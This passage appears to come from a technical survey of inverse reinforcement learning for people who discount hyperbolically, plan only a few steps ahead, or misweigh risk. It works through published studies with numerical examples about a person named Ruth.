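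In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that agrees with the learner's 0.59. But they report a 95% margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and for 50 yes-or-no answers the margin should be nearer 14. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since anyone who did would have said she preferred donuts.

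Agreement with human judges is a limited test because it shows only that the learner's inferences about temptation are roughly like people's, and people may be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### What unlimited data would leave open

The learner was unsure partly because it had seen only three lunches. But Skalse and Abate prove that even if it could watch someone forever, and already knew her discount function, her β and what kind of planner she was, many rewards would still fit her behaviour. These rewards would generally have different best policies under any other discount function.

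Ruth's dinners show how this happens. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, she counts tomorrow's lunch at half its value. Cooking then has a perceived value of 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, the same as the takeaway, so she cooks on half of evenings. Suppose instead that cooking is worth 4 rather than 1, and that she dislikes leftovers, so the lunch is worth −1 rather than 5. The perceived value of cooking is then 4 − 1/2, which is also 3.5, so she still cooks on half of evenings.

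Software that plans her dinners with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose cooking under the true rewards and the takeaway under the alternative. Cooking is worth 5.5 under the true rewards but only 4 − 0.9, or 3.1, under the alternative. Watching more of these evenings won't help the software determine which reward function is correct.

This is potential shaping again. The alternative adds 3 to the reward for entering the state of having leftovers and takes 6 off the reward for leaving it. Since Ruth gives tomorrow half the weight of today, the two changes cancel when she makes her choice at the office door. The next day, every way of using up the leftovers has the same 6 taken off, so her choice among them doesn't change either. In general, one can add any amount x on entering a state and remove x/d(1) on leaving it. Under a second discount function, d₂, the changes add up to

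x × (1 − d₂(1)/d(1))

This is zero only if both functions give the same weight to a delay of one step. For Ruth and the software it is 3 × (1 − 0.9/0.5) = −2.4, which is the difference between 5.5 and 3.1. Because x can be arbitrarily large in either direction, it can always be made large enough to change which action is best.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in almost any environment. The person's actions need only affect how likely she is to reach some state other than the end. In such an environment, if the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the person's discounting but different behaviour under the other discount function. The two reward functions also have different best policies under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to a one-step delay.

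Setting γ to 0.5 would match Ruth's weight for tomorrow, but it would give a lunch in three days a weight of 1/8, when she gives it 1/4. For discount functions that first differ at a longer delay, Skalse and Abate prove the weaker result that the problem arises in at least one environment. Their example is a fork where the person can take a reward at once or walk down a corridor towards later ones. Adding x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the reward t steps along doesn't affect her choice, but it does affect that of anyone who gives that delay a different weight.

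The theorems also apply to people who discount exponentially. If Ruth discounted exponentially at 0.5 a day and the software used 0.9, the same two reward functions would mislead it. The software could avoid this by using her own γ, because the rewards that fit her behaviour would then give the same best policy. This doesn't work for a hyperbolic discounter. Under Ruth's own discount function, exercising is best when she is at the gym's front desk, but going home is best a moment later, so the software has to decide which of these to count as best.

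One candidate for what she really wants is what she prefers from a distance. Skalse and Abate show that if one policy earns more total reward than another without discounting, a person who discounts hyperbolically will also prefer it when she compares them from far enough in advance. In the gym example, one step in advance is enough. If the exercise is one step away and the benefits are two steps away, she values them together at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and wants to go ahead. Exponential discounting gives the same ranking when γ is close enough to 1. Whether her distant preference should count as what she really wants remains open, but software that adopts it will use a different discount function from the one behind her choices.

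These results concern what behaviour alone can establish, so they don't show that a learner will choose the wrong reward function. Other information may rule it out. For example, a prior might make it implausible that Ruth dislikes leftovers. Observing her on Fridays would also help, if the learner assumes that leftovers are worth the same on any day. On a Friday the lunch is three days away, so cooking has a perceived value of 2.25 under the true rewards and 3.75 under the alternative. With β at 1, she would cook on 22% of Fridays in the first case and 56% in the second.

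The proofs also assume that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Without some limit, hyperbolic discounting can give infinite values, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. Skalse and Abate describe the full set of rewards that fit the behaviour of naive and sophisticated planners. They leave that problem open for resolute planners, whose choices can depend on the time even though their rewards don't.

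### Estimating the discount function when the reward is known

The learner in these theorems already knows the discount function. In practice somebody has to estimate it, and the simplest way is to use choices whose rewards are known. Suppose a hyperbolic person can have $100 after D days or $110 a day later. She is indifferent when

100/(1 + kD) = 110/(1 + k(D + 1))

which gives D = 10 − 1/k. If she starts preferring to wait when the first payment is nine days away, k is 1. If she does so at five days, k is 0.2. An exponential discounter would have no switching point at all.

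Schultheis and colleagues extend this idea to people who act continuously and can change course at any time. They assume that the reward function is known and that the person acts optimally given her discounting. When she switches from one action to another, the two must have equal value at that instant, since one was better just before and the other is better just after. They look for the discount function that brings the two values as close together as possible at every observed switch. They approximate the values with a neural network because the values have no simple formula in continuous time.

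The researchers tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, a person either spends her income for an immediate reward or invests it to earn interest at a varying rate. In the other, she moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large one farther away on the other. After adding random error to the switching times, the researchers measured how well different discount functions fitted. The best-fitting functions were close to the one that had generated the data, and the calculated adjustments mostly pointed towards it. The simulations used no human data, so they show only that the method can work when its assumptions are true.

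One of those assumptions is about why people discount. Schultheis and colleagues interpret the discount function as the probability that a reward will still be available. If the risk of losing it is constant and the person knows how large it is, she should discount exponentially. If the risk is constant but she doesn't know its size, each day that the reward survives is evidence that the risk is low. Averaging over the possible risks then gives a hyperbolic curve, under a common assumption about how likely she thinks each one is. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty about the risk.

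This explanation accounts for only part of the reversal. It implies that a person will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but plan to wait for $110 on day 31 rather than take $100 on day 30. If the money is still on offer on day 30, though, she has learned that the risk is small. She now thinks the offer has a 31 in 32 chance of lasting another day, so the $110 is worth about $107 to her and she keeps to her plan. Skalse and Abate call such a person resolute. In Evans and colleagues' model, the person measures the delay afresh at every step, so she gives up her plan and takes the $100. A learner that fitted one of these models to the other kind of person would misinterpret her choices even if it used the right discount curve.

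### Reversals from two systems

People can also reverse their preferences without discounting hyperbolically. Peysakhovich uses a model from psychology in which a fast, automatic system 1 proposes an action and a slower, deliberate system 2 can override it with effort. Each system has its own reward function and exponential discount factor.

His example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. In system 1, the donut has a reward of 1 and the kale 0, while in system 2 the kale has a reward of 1 and the donut −1. Overriding system 1 reduces an option's value by ψ times the system 1 reward she gives up. If she is choosing a snack to eat now, the kale is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so she chooses the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

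Now suppose she chooses today what to eat tomorrow. System 1 discounts more steeply than system 2, so resisting the donut takes less effort relative to the benefit. She chooses the kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of systems 1 and 2. If γ₁ is 0.6 and γ₂ is 0.99, this limit is 3.3. Anyone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 will eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

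Peysakhovich put the two snacks on a grid, kept these discount factors and raised ψ to 5. When the simulated person started next to the donut, she ate it, but from the far corner she walked around it to reach the kale. The distance she kept from the donut depended on whether system 1 was naive or sophisticated. In the naive version, the effort of resisting is calculated at each step as if she would otherwise go on to eat the donut. Walking near it is therefore tiring, so she stayed well away. In the sophisticated version, giving up a donut she was never going to eat takes no effort, so she passed one step away from it.

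He then gave several IRL learners the true discount factors and 50 simulated walks from every possible starting point, with almost no random error. The standard learner inferred that the person liked donuts, because she ate one whenever she started close to it and the learner could explain that only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this inference would give her a donut when, by system 2's reward, she would be better off with nothing. The model assumes that system 2's reward is the person's own, and without that assumption it would be harder to call the standard learner's answer wrong.

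A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 favoured donuts. A learner that assumed sophisticated walkers still ranked the snacks correctly when the data came from naive ones, but a learner that assumed naive walkers made the same mistake as the standard learner when the data came from sophisticated ones. All the models were slow to fit, and methods that improved the fit in small local steps reached very poor solutions. Peysakhovich considers the choice between the naive and sophisticated versions an open empirical question, and Skalse and Abate also leave open which of their planners best describes people.

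## What if people plan only a few steps ahead?

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both give a distant reward some weight, however small. But a person can also ignore it entirely. Someone with a planning depth of h adds up the rewards of the next h steps, starting with the one she is about to take, and leaves out any later ones.

### A short depth is different from a steep discount

Suppose Ruth has a planning depth of 2, so she gives full weight to rewards today and tomorrow and ignores any later ones. A colleague with the same rewards considers every future day but has a discount factor of 0.6. Each can buy the takeaway, worth 3.5, or cook a dinner that is worth 1 and leads to a later outcome. The table gives the perceived value of cooking for each of them.

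| What cooking leads to | Ruth (depth 2) | Colleague (discount factor 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A lunch worth 5 tomorrow | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| A lunch worth 4 tomorrow | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 |
| A stew to share with friends in three days, worth 20 | 1 | 1 + 4.3 = 5.3 |

Both cook when the lunch is worth 5. When it is worth 4, Ruth cooks and her colleague buys the takeaway. With the stew, Ruth buys the takeaway and her colleague cooks.

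Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor can reproduce a fixed planning depth. A planner with depth h gives exactly zero weight to every reward from step h onwards, but a positive discount factor raised to any power is still positive.

A learner that models Ruth's short planning depth as a discount overestimates the value of outcomes within that depth and underestimates the value of those beyond it. With β at 1, she cooks on 92% of evenings when cooking leads to a lunch worth 5. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.6, and knows what the two dinners are worth, infers that the lunch is worth 8.3. On Fridays, when she could make the stew, Ruth buys the takeaway 92% of the time. The learner infers that sharing the stew with her friends is worth nothing to her, and would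 do so with any other discount factor. A learner with the right depth avoids this mistake, but it can't learn from her Friday choices how much she values the meal with her friends. It has to wait until Sunday, when Monday's meal falls within her two-day horizon.

People usually have some idea of what lies beyond their plans. Ruth might not think as far as Monday, but she might know from experience that it is good to have food in the freezer. If she roughly values this at 3, cooking has a perceived value of 4 and she makes the stew. If such estimates were always correct, she would choose as well as someone who planned without limit. A short planning depth therefore distorts her choices only when her estimates of what lies beyond her plan are wrong, so a learner has to model those estimates too.

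### Varying depths and the cost of thinking

Bounded rationality is the idea that people choose sensibly within limits on their time, knowledge and ability to compute. One of the simplest models of it assumes that people plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

How far ahead people plan can also vary with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan fewer steps ahead and a large loss stopped them from considering what came after it. A gym visitor who stops thinking ahead when she gets to the effort of exercising never considers the benefits, so a learner could easily conclude that she doesn't want them.

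People may plan further ahead in some situations than in others because thinking takes effort. Suppose thinking about tomorrow takes Ruth 0.5 units of effort, and she expects it to improve her choice by 2 on the same scale. She will think about tomorrow. If thinking about the following two days takes another 1 unit and she expects to gain only 0.3, she will stop there. She would plan further ahead for a wedding than for a dinner, even if the thinking took the same effort, because she would expect to gain more from it.

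In *Measuring the Cost of Planning with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder describe a project to infer how each person experiences the costs and benefits of planning, using Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. They assume that many poor decisions come from weighing these costs and benefits short-sightedly. The learner then has to infer what a person finds rewarding or unpleasant about planning, as well as what she wants from the outcome.

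Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use a broader kind of cost. In their inverse bounded rational control, a person maximises her reward minus the cost of processing information. Part of this cost comes from departing from a default policy, which one can think of as a habit. For a single choice, if this is the only cost, the best policy is

P(a | s) ∝ habit(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α)

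Here α is the penalty on each unit of information. If the habit gives every action the same probability, this is the noisily rational model with β equal to 1/α. Otherwise, a learner that ignores the habit can misjudge what the person wants. Suppose Ruth values cooking 2 more than the takeaway and α is 1, but her habit gives the takeaway a probability of 95%. She will cook on 28% of evenings, and a learner using the noisily rational model will infer that she values the takeaway 0.9 more than cooking.

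In Jarrett and colleagues' framework, it also takes effort for a person to depart from her default assumptions about how the world works and how to interpret what she observes. She may therefore keep a false belief because correcting it takes too much effort. The framework estimates such limits alongside the reward to describe how someone decides. But other descriptions may also fit the behaviour well, as with the smoker's wish to quit.

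### A ten-step horizon in Google Maps

Limiting the depth can also save the learner time, since it has to recompute a person's plans for every candidate reward. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, on a road network with about 200 million states. Their method first uses a fast algorithm to find the best route to the destination from every point. It then models the driver as noisily rational for the first H steps and as taking the best route from there.

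H limits how much the learner has to compute, but the model still counts every reward on the way to the destination. An earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman set the rewards beyond its horizon to zero, which is closer to planning only a few steps ahead.

The choice of H still affects the inferred reward. When H is 1, the method becomes Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model, and when H has no limit, it becomes Ziebart and colleagues' whole-route model. These models can infer different preferences from the same behaviour, as they did for the driver with three routes from A to B.

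The horizon made little difference to route prediction. In a selection of cities, Barnes and colleagues' best model matched a driver's whole route on 50.3% of trips, compared with 49.9% with H at 1 and 50.1% with no limit. The improvement over existing methods was much larger. Worldwide, the model matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed method based on travel time and penalties.

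Kim and colleagues cite this work as showing that a ten-step horizon predicts routes at least as well as an unlimited one. But the model includes the rest of the route, so the result doesn't show that drivers look only ten steps ahead.

### One reward and several discount factors

Another approach sets no limit on how many steps ahead people plan, but gives each person her own discount factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the learner observes several experts who share one reward function. In an intensive care unit, for example, some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. The doctors might all want the same outcomes, with the quicker ones giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient.

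Cao and colleagues' result about two discount factors assumed that the learner knew both. Yao and colleagues show that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the behaviour or, apart from an added constant, exactly one does, and that reward may not be the true one.

To illustrate both cases, suppose Ruth and a colleague have the same rewards and a β of 1, but Ruth discounts at 0.9 a day and her colleague at 0.5. Cooking is worse than the takeaway by 2.5 tonight but leads to a lunch worth 5 tomorrow. After discounting, cooking is better by 2 for Ruth, and the two options are equal for her colleague. A learner that correctly assumes 0.9 for Ruth but wrongly assumes 0.7 for her colleague can still explain these choices, but only by inferring that cooking is worse by 7 tonight and that the lunch is worth 10.

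Suppose the learner also observes Fridays, when the lunch is three days away. Cooking is better by 1.1 for Ruth and worse by 1.9 for her colleague, but the rewards the learner inferred imply differences of 0.3 and −3.6. No other rewards fit all four observations with the wrong discount factors, so the learner can reject those discount factors. Yao and colleagues report that with more than two experts, usually only a small set of discount factors are compatible with any reward, so in many applications the learner can identify both the discount factors and the reward.

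This depends on everyone sharing one reward. If Ruth's colleague dislikes leftovers, the learner may wrongly infer that he is impatient. It also depends on the experts discounting future rewards exponentially. Yao and colleagues count the method as successful if it finds a reward that reproduces each expert's behaviour, but a model that assumes the wrong kind of short-sightedness might reproduce that behaviour with the wrong reward.

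### Letting the depth change from moment to moment

Kim and colleagues wanted a model in which the same person could plan further ahead in some situations than in others. They used data from two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit by a car. In the other, 47 people overtook traffic on a three-lane highway and scored more for driving faster. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant.

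Their method builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that plays the game. The other learns to tell the policy's moves from the participant's, and this produces a reward that favours moves typical of the participant. The policy then learns to earn that reward, and the process repeats.

State-Conditional AIRL first trains four policies on one shared reward, each with a different depth. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for drivers, and each step lasts a fifth of a second. A policy with a depth of 5 is credited directly with the rewards from the next five steps, and another network estimates the value of what follows. This estimate has the same role as Ruth's vague feeling about the freezer.

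The researchers then freeze the policies and fit a router, a small network that gives each depth a weight according to the current state. The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s)

where πʰ is the policy with depth h and p(h | s) is its weight. When a car was close, for example, the pedestrian policy with a depth of 3 waited about 41% of the time and the one with a depth of 10 about 23%. If the router gave half the weight to each, the model would predict waiting 32% of the time.

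Kim and colleagues tested the models on maps and traffic scenarios held back from training. The table shows how often participants took the action that each model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| State-Conditional AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
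| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the depth vary with the state gave the best result of any method that learned a reward. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from modelling foresight. In one of the highway training runs, standard AIRL scored 0.624 and State-Conditional AIRL scored 0.720, but giving the four policies equal weight in every state scored 0.688. Averaging several policies can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to planning, and the study has no baseline that averages four policies of the same depth. The router also learned directly from the participants' actions, an advantage that standard AIRL didn't have.

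The highway scores are also low in absolute terms. Participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out states, so a model that always predicted this would have scored higher than every method that learned a reward, and the same as direct imitation. When the models played the game, State-Conditional AIRL did somewhat better. Its pedestrians waited 4.9 percentage points less often than the participants did, compared with 15.5 points less often for standard AIRL.

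### Depth, anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects how people plan, it might be related to their personalities. Kim and colleagues found that the depth varied less for pedestrians who reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033). After they controlled for scores in the game, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant.

The correlation with anxiety also depended on how long the researchers trained the router. The router that predicted held-out actions best gave a correlation of only −0.08. The researchers chose a longer training time partly because it gave more consistent depth measures across training runs. They also simulated participants whose mixture of depths never changed with the state, and the measure still correlated with anxiety at −0.24. The result may therefore reflect which depths anxious people use overall rather than how they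 adapt to each situation.

To test for a link with impulsivity, the researchers compared the inferred planning depth near other vehicles with the depth elsewhere. Pedestrians generally planned less far ahead when a car was near, while drivers planned further. In both games, these shifts tended to be larger in more impulsive people. The correlation for drivers was 0.290 (p = 0.048), or 0.423 (p = 0.003) after controlling for score. For pedestrians it was −0.175, or −0.245 with the same control, and neither was significant. The drivers' result needs replication, because participants' ranking by this shift was only weakly consistent between training runs (correlations of about 0.2).

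### Does better prediction mean a better reward?

State-Conditional AIRL predicted behaviour better than standard AIRL, but the two methods inferred similar rewards. For pedestrians, the rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with about 0.80 between runs of State-Conditional AIRL with different random seeds and 0.85 between such runs of standard AIRL. Limiting the planning depth therefore changed the pedestrians' rewards only a little more than rerunning the training did. For drivers in the highway game, the correlation between methods was 0.86, about the same as between repeated runs of either method.

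This suggests that most of the improvement came from how the model turned rewards into actions. The rewards could still be wrong, because the two methods are similar enough that they could make the same mistakes. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of agreement. It can be high when two rewards differ about a rare but important state, and potential shaping can lower it even when the rewards imply the same best policy.

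One comparison shows that the inferred rewards were more than a summary of what participants did. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian game into ten kinds of situation, by whether the person was on the road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped in six. This makes sense if people want to get across and wait only because of what might happen next.

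However, the policies did not learn to wait from the inferred reward alone. During training, the researchers added a bonus for getting across quickly and a penalty for being hit by a car. The inferred reward may therefore leave out some of the pedestrians' fear of being hit, because the penalty the researchers chose already accounts for it. Kim and colleagues treat the inferred reward as a description of a participant within one game. They don't claim it is the true reward, and they don't apply it to environments that work differently.

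Predicting more of the same behaviour can't show whether a model has correctly separated how far ahead people plan from what they want. A learner can predict equally well that Ruth will buy the takeaway on Friday 92% of the time whether it assumes that she plans two days ahead and would love to share a stew with her friends, or that she plans without limit and doesn't care about seeing them. Kim and colleagues suggest changing how far ahead people can plan, for example by putting them under time pressure. If the model has separated the two correctly, the inferred planning depth should fall and the inferred reward should stay the same. One could also remind Ruth on Friday that her friends are free on Monday. If she then starts making the stew, she probably wanted to see them all along.

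## What happens when people misjudge or misweigh probabilities?

Ruth might also decide against the stew because she is afraid of burning it. The noisily rational model assumes that she knows the odds and gives them the correct weight. If either assumption is wrong, a learner will mistake her error about the odds for evidence of how much she wants the stew.

### Three reasons for playing safe

In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) asked 23 students in Beijing to inflate 30 balloons each on a screen. Every pump added 10 points, but if a balloon burst, the student lost all the points for it. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so the best strategy was to stop at the 64th. The students averaged 29 pumps per balloon, including balloons that burst before they chose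 to stop.

Suppose a student stops after 29 pumps, with 290 points. The next pump has a 1 in 99 chance of bursting the balloon and would gain her about 7 points on average. She may misjudge the odds, since nobody told the students how often the balloons burst. If she thinks the risk is greater than 1 in 30, it makes sense to stop. Or she may know that the risk is about 1%, but give it the weight of a 4% risk when she chooses. She may also know the risk and weigh it correctly, but hate losing points. If a lost point matters four times as much to her as a gained one, she will still stop.

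She behaves the same way in each case, but software that played for her should not always do the same thing. If she has a false belief about the odds, she would want the software to keep pumping once she learned the real ones. If she hates losing points, she would still want it to stop. If she misweighs a risk she already knows about, it is less clear whether the software should copy her or correct her.

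Liu and colleagues suggest that the students were averse to risk and that they never learned the odds. Their inferred reward can't separate these explanations, because it gives weight to features such as whether the previous balloon burst at the same point. A student who reacts to a recent burst may only be updating her beliefs about the odds, but the method counts her reaction as part of what she wants.

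Other choices can help distinguish misweighing from a dislike of risk. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. A reward function can explain this if each dollar beyond the first $100 matters less to them. For example, if $130 is worth only 1.2 times as much to someone as $100, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as much as the certain payment.

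If both probabilities are divided by four, she chooses between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. If she weighs probabilities correctly, both options lose three quarters of their value and she still prefers the $100 option. If she instead treats 80% as 61%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26%, and values money in proportion to its amount, her preference reverses. She takes the certain $100 over the 80% chance of $130, which she values at $79, but prefers the 20% chance of $130, which she values at $34, to the 25% chance of $100, which she values at $29. No reward function can explain both choices under the assumption that she weighs probabilities correctly and makes no random errors.

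### Prospect theory and the overvalued prize

These weights come from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. It has two main parts. One is a value function, which measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what the person already has:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

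v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes each extra unit matter slightly less than the one before, and the 2.25 makes losses count more than equal gains. With this value function alone, a person would refuse an even chance of winning or losing money unless she stood to win about 2.5 times what she could lose.

The other part is a weighting function, which replaces the probability p of an outcome with a weight:

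w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

In the 1992 version, g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With g at 0.61, people overweight gains with a probability below about a third and underweight more likely ones.

Suppose Ruth is considering a raffle ticket with a 5% chance of winning a weekend by the sea, which is worth 100 to her. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that she values gains in proportion to their size, so only the weighting distorts her choice. The weight of a 5% chance is

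w(0.05) = 0.161/1.222 = 0.13

She therefore treats the ticket as worth 13, when it is worth 5 on average. A learner that assumes she uses the true probability infers that the weekend is worth about 263 to her, because a 5% chance of a prize that size is worth about 13. If software acting on this estimate could book the weekend directly, it would pay up to 263 for a weekend she values at 100.

The size and direction of the error depend on the odds. The table shows what the learner would infer about the same weekend if it were the prize in raffles with different odds.

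| Chance of winning | Weight Ruth gives it | Inferred value of a weekend worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 553 |
| 5% | 13% | 263 |
| 20% | 26% | 130 |
| 50% | 42% | 84 |
| 80% | 61% | 76 |
| 95% | 79% | 83 |

The learner can therefore rank prizes wrongly. If Ruth had an 80% chance of winning a bicycle worth 150, the learner would infer that the bicycle was worth 114 and conclude that she preferred the weekend. Including the curved value function, with its exponent of 0.88, reduces the overestimate of the weekend but does not remove it. Ruth would then exchange her 5% chance of the weekend for a guaranteed payment of about 10, and the learner would infer that the weekend was worth about 200.

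Unlikely losses produce a larger error, because loss aversion adds to the overweighting. With g at 0.69, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 11%. If Ruth could lose 100, and again responds in proportion to the amount, she would treat the risk as equal to giving up a sure gain of 0.11 × 2.25 × 100, or about 25. The learner would infer that the loss was worth −500.

When a gamble has several outcomes, weighting each probability separately can make it look better than a superior gamble. A 5% chance of 100 plus a 5% chance of 99 is slightly worse than a 10% chance of 100, but someone who weighted this way would value the worse gamble at 0.13 × 199, or 26, and the better one at only 19. As *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains, the 1992 version of prospect theory avoids such choices by ranking the outcomes and weighting cumulative probabilities. The 100 gets a weight of w(0.05),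 and the 99 gets w(0.10) − w(0.05). The worse gamble's perceived value is then just below the better one's.

### Inferring which dangers a driver allows for

People differ in how they treat risk, so a learner could infer each person's attitude to risk from her behaviour instead of assuming that everyone uses the 1992 curve. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) do this in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, which extends earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar. They describe what the person wants by costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and assume that she judges an uncertain cost by a coherent risk measure.

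A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and the average is one example. To be coherent, it has to follow four rules. An option that never costs more than another, whatever happens, can't be riskier. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount, and doubling every cost doubles the risk. Finally, taking on two risks together is never worse than the sum of the two taken separately. Any measure that follows these rules can be written as

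risk of Z = the largest average of Z under any probability distribution in P

Here Z is the uncertain cost, and P is the set of distributions the person allows for, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. She minimises the average cost if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every possible distribution.

Suppose a driver follows a car that has a 30% chance of braking. Staying close leads to a loss of 10 if the car brakes and no loss otherwise, while dropping back always leads to a loss of 4. The average loss from staying close is only 3. But if the driver allows for any chance of braking between 20% and 50%, and judges staying close by the worst case, 50%, she expects a loss of 5 and drops back.

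An observer who knows the costs can work backwards from the driver's choices to learn about her envelope. Dropping back shows that she allows for at least a 40% chance of braking, and staying close would show that she allows for no more than 40%. Singh and colleagues' algorithm starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed choice to rule some out. In one simulation, about 20 observations were enough to approximate the envelope closely. Singh and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, unlimited observations of a person who never errs would let the algorithm predict her choices exactly, though it might not find her exact envelope.

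The problem is harder when the costs are unknown, because the driver's choice depends on probability multiplied by cost. She might drop back because she expects the car to brake, or because she especially dislikes collisions. Singh and colleagues can infer the products first, then try to split each into a probability and a cost, using the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. They also fix the sum of the cost weights at one, since doubling all the costs would not change her behaviour.

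An envelope with more than one distribution can also represent a dislike of not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who will win $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the urn with the known mixture. They also prefer it when black wins, so the reason can't be that they think the other urn has too few red balls. Someone who allows for anything between 30% and 70% red in the unknown urn will judge it by the worst case, a 30% chance of winning, whichever colour wins.

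### The driving game

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front accelerated, braked or did nothing (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They had about a minute to practise, then drove for a minute to train the learner and another to test it.

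The learner estimated each person's cost weights and risk envelope together. Allowing for risk reduced the error in predicting following distance for all ten participants, compared with a noisily rational learner that used the true probabilities. The reduction ranged from 2.6% to 22% and averaged about 11%.

The largest improvement was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. The learner inferred that this person allowed for a 50% to 85% chance of braking. When the cars were close at one point, it correctly predicted braking with a probability of 0.89, while the standard learner predicted some trajectories that brought the cars even closer together. Another participant stayed about three car lengths behind and seemed to use roughly the true probabilities, so the two learners did about equally well.

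Allowing for risk also changed some of the inferred costs. One participant seemed to give very little weight to the chance of braking but to be unsure how often the car would accelerate. The standard learner put 23% of this person's total cost weight on falling behind and 19% on getting too close, while the learner with the risk envelope put 64% and 7% on them. The true weights are unknown, but the comparison shows that a person's apparent priorities can depend heavily on how the learner treats risk.

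The experiment can't show why a participant acted as though braking was likely. She may have misjudged the odds after seeing only a minute or two of driving, or judged them correctly and wanted a margin of safety. The risk envelope describes both cases the same way, so it improves predictions but doesn't show whether she would drive differently if she knew the odds.

### Robots that expect people to play safe

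Kwon and colleagues used prospect theory to predict people's behaviour from their rewards, rather than to infer their rewards from behaviour. They assumed that a robot already knew those rewards and the true odds.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most people chose to stop, which was the better choice on average. But most also stopped when the chance was only 5%, even though accelerating was then the better choice. This held whether or not they knew the odds and whether or not they had a time limit.

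The noisily rational model can't predict that most people will choose the worse option. A model based on prospect theory could, by overweighting the chance of a red light and the cost of the ticket. It fitted people's choices much better than the noisily rational model when the risk was 5%, but no better when it was 95%. When one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time, so the distortion mattered mainly when the options were close in value.

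In another task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average, at 21 points, but most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable one. Prospect theory again fitted better. However, the researchers scored the models on the same choices used to fit them, which favours a model with more adjustable parameters.

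The prediction still helped when ten people later built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. When it used the prospect-theory model, it got in their way less, and they finished significantly faster.

A learner that uses prospect theory to infer a reward has to estimate the reward and the distortion together. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action could have many outcomes, including rare collisions. One learner assumed that people average over the outcomes correctly. Another estimated the parameters of prospect theory along with how much people cared about features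 such as progress and collisions.

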